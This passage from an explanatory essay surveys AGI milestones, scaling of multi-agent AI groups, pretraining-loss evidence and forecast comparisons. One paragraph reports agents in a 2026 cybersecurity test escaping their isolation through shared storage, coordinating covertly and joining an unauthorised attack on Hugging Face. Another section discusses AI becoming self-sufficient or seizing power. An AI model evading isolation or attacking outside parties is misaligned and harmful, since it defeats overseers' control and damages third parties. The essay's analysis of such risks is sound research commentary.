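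Other research measures how quickly the benefit of extra agents shrinks. In 1913 Max Ringelmann published data showing that people who pull on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. The formula that fits his data implies that eight people pull about as hard as three would separately (8^0.55 ≈ 3.1). *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) fits the same formula to language models that debate their answers. Eight models were equivalent to about 1.3 on hard arithmetic problems and barely more than one on hard knowledge questions. This is weak evidence about teamwork, because the agents all answered the same question instead of dividing up a job, and agents that know the same things can learn little from one another.

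Experiments by Ord, which Imas and colleagues cite, bear more directly on the model. In the model, a large firm's output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power c. Ord's results put c between 0.48 and 0.68 for AI, so doubling the number of agents raises output by 39% to 60%. With these values, the formula for best size gives AI firms only two to five copies. Imas and colleagues warn that such figures understate the value of a group, because a group can finish sooner.

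*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building software each processed the least text in groups of about eight. In larger groups, coordination increased the amount. The similarity to the seven copies in the example is a coincidence, because the study measured the text processed rather than the agents' output, and Imas and colleagues chose the constant 1.75 only to make their example concrete.

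### Groups that organised themselves

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, used to think that people would have to design organisations for AI agents as carefully as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he says he was wrong. His main evidence is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which thousands of agents produced in 88 hours. OpenAI divided the agents into a few groups, changed their direction once, and used its Codex software to pass the best ideas between groups. Within each group, the agents shared ideas on their own. They sent about 2.7 million messages in all.

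The proof shows that thousands of agents can work on one problem without a human manager, but not how much the agents gained from working together. To measure that, OpenAI would have to give the same computing power to agents that couldn't communicate. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, doubts the gain was large. Nine days after the company announced the proof, he told Dwarkesh Patel that coordination among agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, compared with single agents' ability to work for a long time. He also said agents in training easily settle into working separately.

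Mollick disagrees with Imas and colleagues about whether an incident in July 2026 was a failure of coordination. About 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown of coordination because the agents held false beliefs about how the test would score them and didn't simply do their assigned tasks. Mollick counts it as coordination for a bad purpose. His reading seems better, since 700 agents that couldn't work together would have been much less dangerous. The operators had lost control of the agents, which is a different problem from the agents failing to cooperate.

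### Mathematics with a proof checker

Two other projects in 2026 used dozens of agents to translate known mathematics into a form a computer can check. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* describes a similar project for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. That project took 24 days, and the company's staff directed the agents.

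Automatic checking probably made coordination much easier. Suppose 50 agents each write one part of a proof, and each part has a 95% chance of being right. Without checking, the whole proof is right about 8% of the time (0.95^50). If a program rejects every faulty part and the agents redo those parts, they need an average of about 53 attempts in total to get all 50 parts right.

A proof checker also simplifies handoffs, because an agent can rely on the exact statement of another agent's result without reading the proof or trusting whoever wrote it. This prevents much of the lost context and poor checking that Cemri and colleagues found. But the checker can't detect that someone has stated the wrong theorem, and it doesn't help divide up the work. In these two projects, the agents could follow proofs that mathematicians had already published. The Navier–Stokes problem had no such proof, so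 it is better evidence that agents can organise an unfamiliar project.

Most office work has nothing like a proof checker. Software tests come closest, but a program can pass all its tests and still not do what the customer wanted. If twenty agents prepare a company's marketing plan, a mistaken assumption about the customers can spread through the whole plan, and no program will reject the result. So success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well groups of agents would run an ordinary business.

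### Can coordination be tested?

There is no standard test of how well AI agents work together. Imas and colleagues propose giving work to larger and larger groups of identical copies of an AI system, with the same computing power for each copy, and measuring how output grows. If 16 copies do four times as much as one, the exponent is 0.5. If they do twelve times as much, it is about 0.9. Researchers could run this test before anyone deployed the system, so it could give earlier warning than economic statistics.

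But the result would depend heavily on the task. A hundred agents answering separate customers do a hundred times the work of one, which gives an exponent of 1 without any coordination. When each step of a calculation depends on the one before it, extra agents may add nothing, so the exponent is close to 0. A benchmark would need a fixed set of projects that agents can split up only if they coordinate, and people would disagree about which projects to include, just as they do about the tasks in a test of generality.

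The score would also depend on the rules the agents follow. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system, built at Harvard's Kempner Institute, in which agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. It suggests that better rules, as well as better models, can make groups more capable. The model of Imas and colleagues instead treats coordination as a fixed skill of each agent, like coding, and averages the agents' scores across the firm. If coordination comes largely from the rules, a company could quickly improve it without a new model.

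Another simplifying assumption is that there is only one kind of AI. Suppose a developer trained one model with the coder's skills and another with the writer's. Teams of the two models would raise AI's competence from 1.8 to 5, just as teams of people do, even if coordination didn't improve. The human advantage from mosaic intelligence may therefore last only until companies combine specialised models.

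Imas and colleagues stress that their results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They expect that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited computing capacity would probably prevent one firm from taking over a market. The threshold of 1 is less important in practice than in the mathematics. At a coordination of 0.999, the best firm already has about 1,750 members, and demand limits how large a firm can usefully become in any real market. The prediction that better coordination leads to larger AI firms is more robust than the prediction of a sudden jump. Economists could test the more robust prediction by recording how many agents each firm runs as well as how many people it employs.

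### General intelligence in a group

If organisation matters this much, a group might be generally intelligent even if none of its members is. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". Neely (2026) quotes their view in *Agent networks* that the intelligence of such a network lies in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect its members. On this view, a well-organised group can outperform a nominally smarter single model.

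In the 2025 talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, DeepMind researcher Kalesha Bullard proposed studying "coalitional skill games", in which agents with different skills form groups to do tasks that none of them could do alone.

Bratton and colleagues expect groups of AI to be able to do more than the model of Imas and colleagues allows. In that model, a group consists of identical copies, so adding copies doesn't widen the range of things it can do. Bratton and colleagues consider networks of different models, tools and people, which can do things that none of their parts can do alone. They therefore still measure generality, but of the whole network.

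But a large company already meets this description. Its staff could do almost any kind of intellectual work between them before it bought any AI. A test of AI would therefore have to exclude the people in the group or measure how much they contribute. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, needed one researcher to direct dozens of agents for 11 days. If the next project of that size needed only an hour of someone's time, the agents would have taken over more of the work, even if no single model had improved.

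Group abilities also matter for regulation, because safety-testing each model separately could miss an ability that appears only when hundreds of models share information, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Neely argues that accountability should follow capability, so a named person should be responsible for the whole system, not just the model inside it.

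## Which specific milestones have been proposed, and how do they change forecasts?

The most developed proposed milestones are AI that does AI research without people and AI that could survive without people. Forecasts for these and similar milestones range from 2027 to 2116. Choosing a different milestone can move a forecast by decades. However, the widest gap between current forecasters comes mainly from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and little of it comes from definitions.

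The policy researcher Helen Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which is easy to point at from far away but is many separate points up close. In the early 2000s, when AI could do little more than filter spam or read postcodes, "AGI" was a useful term for much more capable systems. Today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall far short of others. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still think it is at least a decade away.

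The vagueness would have mattered less if AI had improved as evenly as a child growing up, since it would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because AI is jagged, the dates could be far apart. Toner therefore advises anyone who expects AGI to change everything to name the event that would cause the change and explain why. She suggests four:

| Milestone | What it could lead to |
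|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | AI that improves itself faster and faster |
| AI as adaptable as people | Massive and permanent job losses |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI that no longer needs people and could get rid of them |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise matters morally | A radical change in how people should treat AI |

People who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go can say so, or use the word "superintelligence". She thinks superintelligence is still distant enough to be a useful direction. One of her readers replied that people are already diluting that word too.

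### AI that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra proposed the self-sufficiency milestone in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI would reach it once a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Some people were saying that Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. Cotra disagreed, but thought a less debatable milestone would be more useful than an argument about the word.

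To survive, the AI systems would have to use robots to maintain their power supply and data centres and to replace whatever wore out. They could make the first extra copies of themselves by improving their software so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that they would need more hardware, so they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power stations. To keep growing, they would also have to find new materials and energy sources, cope with the heat and pollution from their industry, and protect themselves from disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

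This test exposes jaggedness, because strength at one task doesn't make up for failure at another. If the systems could run every chip factory but couldn't make one essential part for a lithography machine, they would last only until the spares ran out.

The AI systems must also be doing the work already, or be able to take it over quickly enough. If people still maintained the power stations, AI that could in theory build maintenance robots might run out of electricity before it had built enough of them. Cotra considers it an advantage that the milestone depends on deployment. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a long delay therefore disagrees with her about the future, not just about a definition. Her argument is more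 convincing for AI companies and chip designers, who already automate aggressively, than for mines and power grids.

She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. By her forecast, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI would probably carry on for centuries.

She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it could support itself would soon shut down. But AI might take control earlier and make people do the physical work, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

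Nobody can run the full test of AI self-sufficiency, and Cotra expects a confusing period in which a few people still do odd jobs and no one knows whether AI could manage without them. Engineers could test parts of it, such as by having AI run a chip factory for a year and counting how often people had to step in. Self-sufficiency would come too late to give much warning as an economic measure, because an economy that could run without people would already look a lot like the fully automated one that Binder modelled.

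### AI that does AI research

The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", divides the automation of AI research into stages. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define the first, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define the other two:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
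- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

The first two definitions compare AI alone with people alone, so a company may meet them while its people are still very useful. Suppose a company's engineers could write 100 features a year without AI, AI could write 110 without the engineers, and together they could write 400. If the company had to choose between them, it would keep the AI, so it has an Automated Coder, even though firing the engineers would cut its output by almost three-quarters.

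AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had based its forecasts on METR's time horizons, but by August it saw serious weaknesses in that method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. For example, if uplift rose from 1.5 to 2 in six months, it would reach 3 six months later, because the excess over one would go from 0.5 to 1 to 2.

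### Why the forecasts moved in November

The biggest reason for the group's November update was METR's investigation of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

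Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was therefore progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would have historically. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

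Their methods put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because several depend on data from the same company, including METR's estimate, staff reports of their own speedup, and Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does. METR's earlier trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

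METR's estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, as Lorica notes. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

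*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup in late 2025, which may have come from the same improvement in training, arriving later. Epoch AI likewise found that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025.

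If this explanation is right, Anthropic's speedup was a one-off change and not the start of AI accelerating its own development. But that might not delay the Superhuman AI Researcher much. One of the AI Futures Project's methods assumes the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it still gives a date before the end of 2027.

### What falling loss shows

OpenAI published a second kind of evidence on 22 November 2026, after the AI Futures Project's update. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training.

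*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and the model's score is the average loss over many tokens. If the average loss is *L*, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L).

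The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the probabilities follow from the formula:

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

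OpenAI tested the 13 models in the record on its own code, which it had kept out of their training, and METR analysed the results. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the faster rate, going from 0.76 to OpenAI's next range would take five or six months.

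The record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining started improving quickly again, but the sevenfold figure exaggerates the change because the earlier period was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If the fall since February 2026 reflects work since early 2024, the average over the whole period is about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate.

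Some of the earlier slowness may be measurement error. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the record doesn't correct for this. For example, a passage with a total loss of 80 has an average loss per token of 0.80 if it is divided into 100 tokens, but 0.89 if it is divided into 90 longer ones, even if the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI also acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

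A bigger limitation is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss record, stresses this limitation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Loss can also change without a matching change in capability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two capability indexes. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, for example when they reason at length.

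Pachocki also wants to use loss as a safety milestone. AI companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how much such a limit might slow progress. He found that openly released reasoning models with the same loss improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve their rate of progress.

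It is easy to measure when a model reaches a particular loss, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. We also can't tell from the loss how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research.

### One survey, two dates

The clearest example of wording changing a forecast comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and her colleagues conducted in October 2023 and published in 2024. The median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour, when they can do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first.

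The survey randomly assigned each researcher one of the two questions, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI. The 69-year gap therefore probably comes from the wording, which led one group to think about particular jobs.

By comparison, the median for high-level machine intelligence had moved 13 years in the year since the previous survey. Changing the wording thus moved the median about five times as far as everything that happened in AI that year, including the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The survey doesn't show which date is closer to what researchers believed, so quoting 2047 alone as the experts' forecast is misleading. Both forecasts are also dated, since the researchers gave them before reasoning models or useful coding agents existed.

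### Comparing current forecasts

A newer survey still gives distant dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The table compares their answers with the other forecasts:

| Exact milestone | Who forecast it, and when | Forecast |
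|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, October 2023 | Median 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, October 2023 | Median 2116 |
| AI could keep copying itself indefinitely if everyone died | Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| A company would fire its software engineers before giving up AI for coding | Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |
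| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Experts, April–May 2026 | Median 2050 |
| The same | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Median 2047 |
| A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

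The AI Futures Project's 2027 date and the experts' 2050 date can't be fairly compared, because the first covers one occupation and the second covers all non-physical ones. Someone could accept both without contradiction if they believed that AI will soon do AI research but will take decades to master law, teaching and management.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a fairer comparison, and here definitions explain little of the gap. Each standard is stricter in one respect. The AI Futures Project requires AI to beat top experts at "virtually all" tasks, while the institute requires it to beat only the 90th percentile, but in "every" occupation. If AI took until 2050 to outperform a strong human psychotherapist, that one job would delay the institute's milestone by decades, but it might not affect the AI Futures Project's. Nobody has measured how many years the requirement to cover every occupation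 adds.

Each forecast also assumes something that makes its date earlier. The institute's respondents had to assume that the milestone arrives this century. An expert who thinks there is a 30% chance of this by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2100 would answer 2050, because 30% is half of 60%, although their actual 50% date is later. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Removing the institute's assumption would widen the gap between the forecasts, while removing the AI Futures Project's would narrow it.

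The institute asked its questions before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic came out, so some of its experts may have changed their dates since. But in August, Kokotajlo already expected automated AI research before 2029, so the new evidence doesn't explain most of the gap. The gap mostly reflects a disagreement about whether AI will soon be able to do research by itself, and whether that would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. The AI Futures Project expects the second step to take months. Cotra's forecast also suggests that the disagreement is about how AI will develop, rather than just definitions. Her milestone requires AI to do mining and manufacturing as well as office work, yet she expects it more than a decade before the institute's median expert expects AI to master office work alone.

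Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Averaging these dates would be meaningless because they refer to different events.

### When a milestone misleads

Checking specific predictions can show that AI is behind a forecast on one kind of progress and ahead on another, which a forecast of only "AGI in 2027" could not show. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. By November, however, AI's contribution to research speed appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario.

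Even when a milestone is precisely defined, outsiders may not be able to check whether it has been reached. Whether a Superhuman AI Researcher exists depends on what a company would choose in a certain situation, and no company has to make that choice or tell anyone what it would be. To check, outsiders would need the kind of access METR had at Anthropic and the right to publish what they found.

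AI can also reach a milestone without the expected consequences. AI that passed Turing's imitation game did not transform society, and Trammell and Korinek's models allow automated research to have only a moderate effect on growth. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

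AI can have major effects before it reaches the milestones expected to precede them. If METR is right, AI was already speeding up research substantially in 2026, though people were still doing much of the work and no company had a Superhuman AI Researcher. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anyone waiting for full automation as the first sign of faster research would have missed this speedup. Similarly, employers could cut many jobs using AI that is much less adaptable than people, and AI could seize power while it still needed people to run the power stations.

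Forecasters can reduce both problems by giving separate probabilities for the milestone and for what follows. For example, someone might give a 60% chance that AI can do all AI research by 2028, and a 50% chance that, if it can, research will go ten times faster within a year. If AI reached the milestone but research became only twice as fast, the forecaster would know to rethink the second estimate and keep the first.
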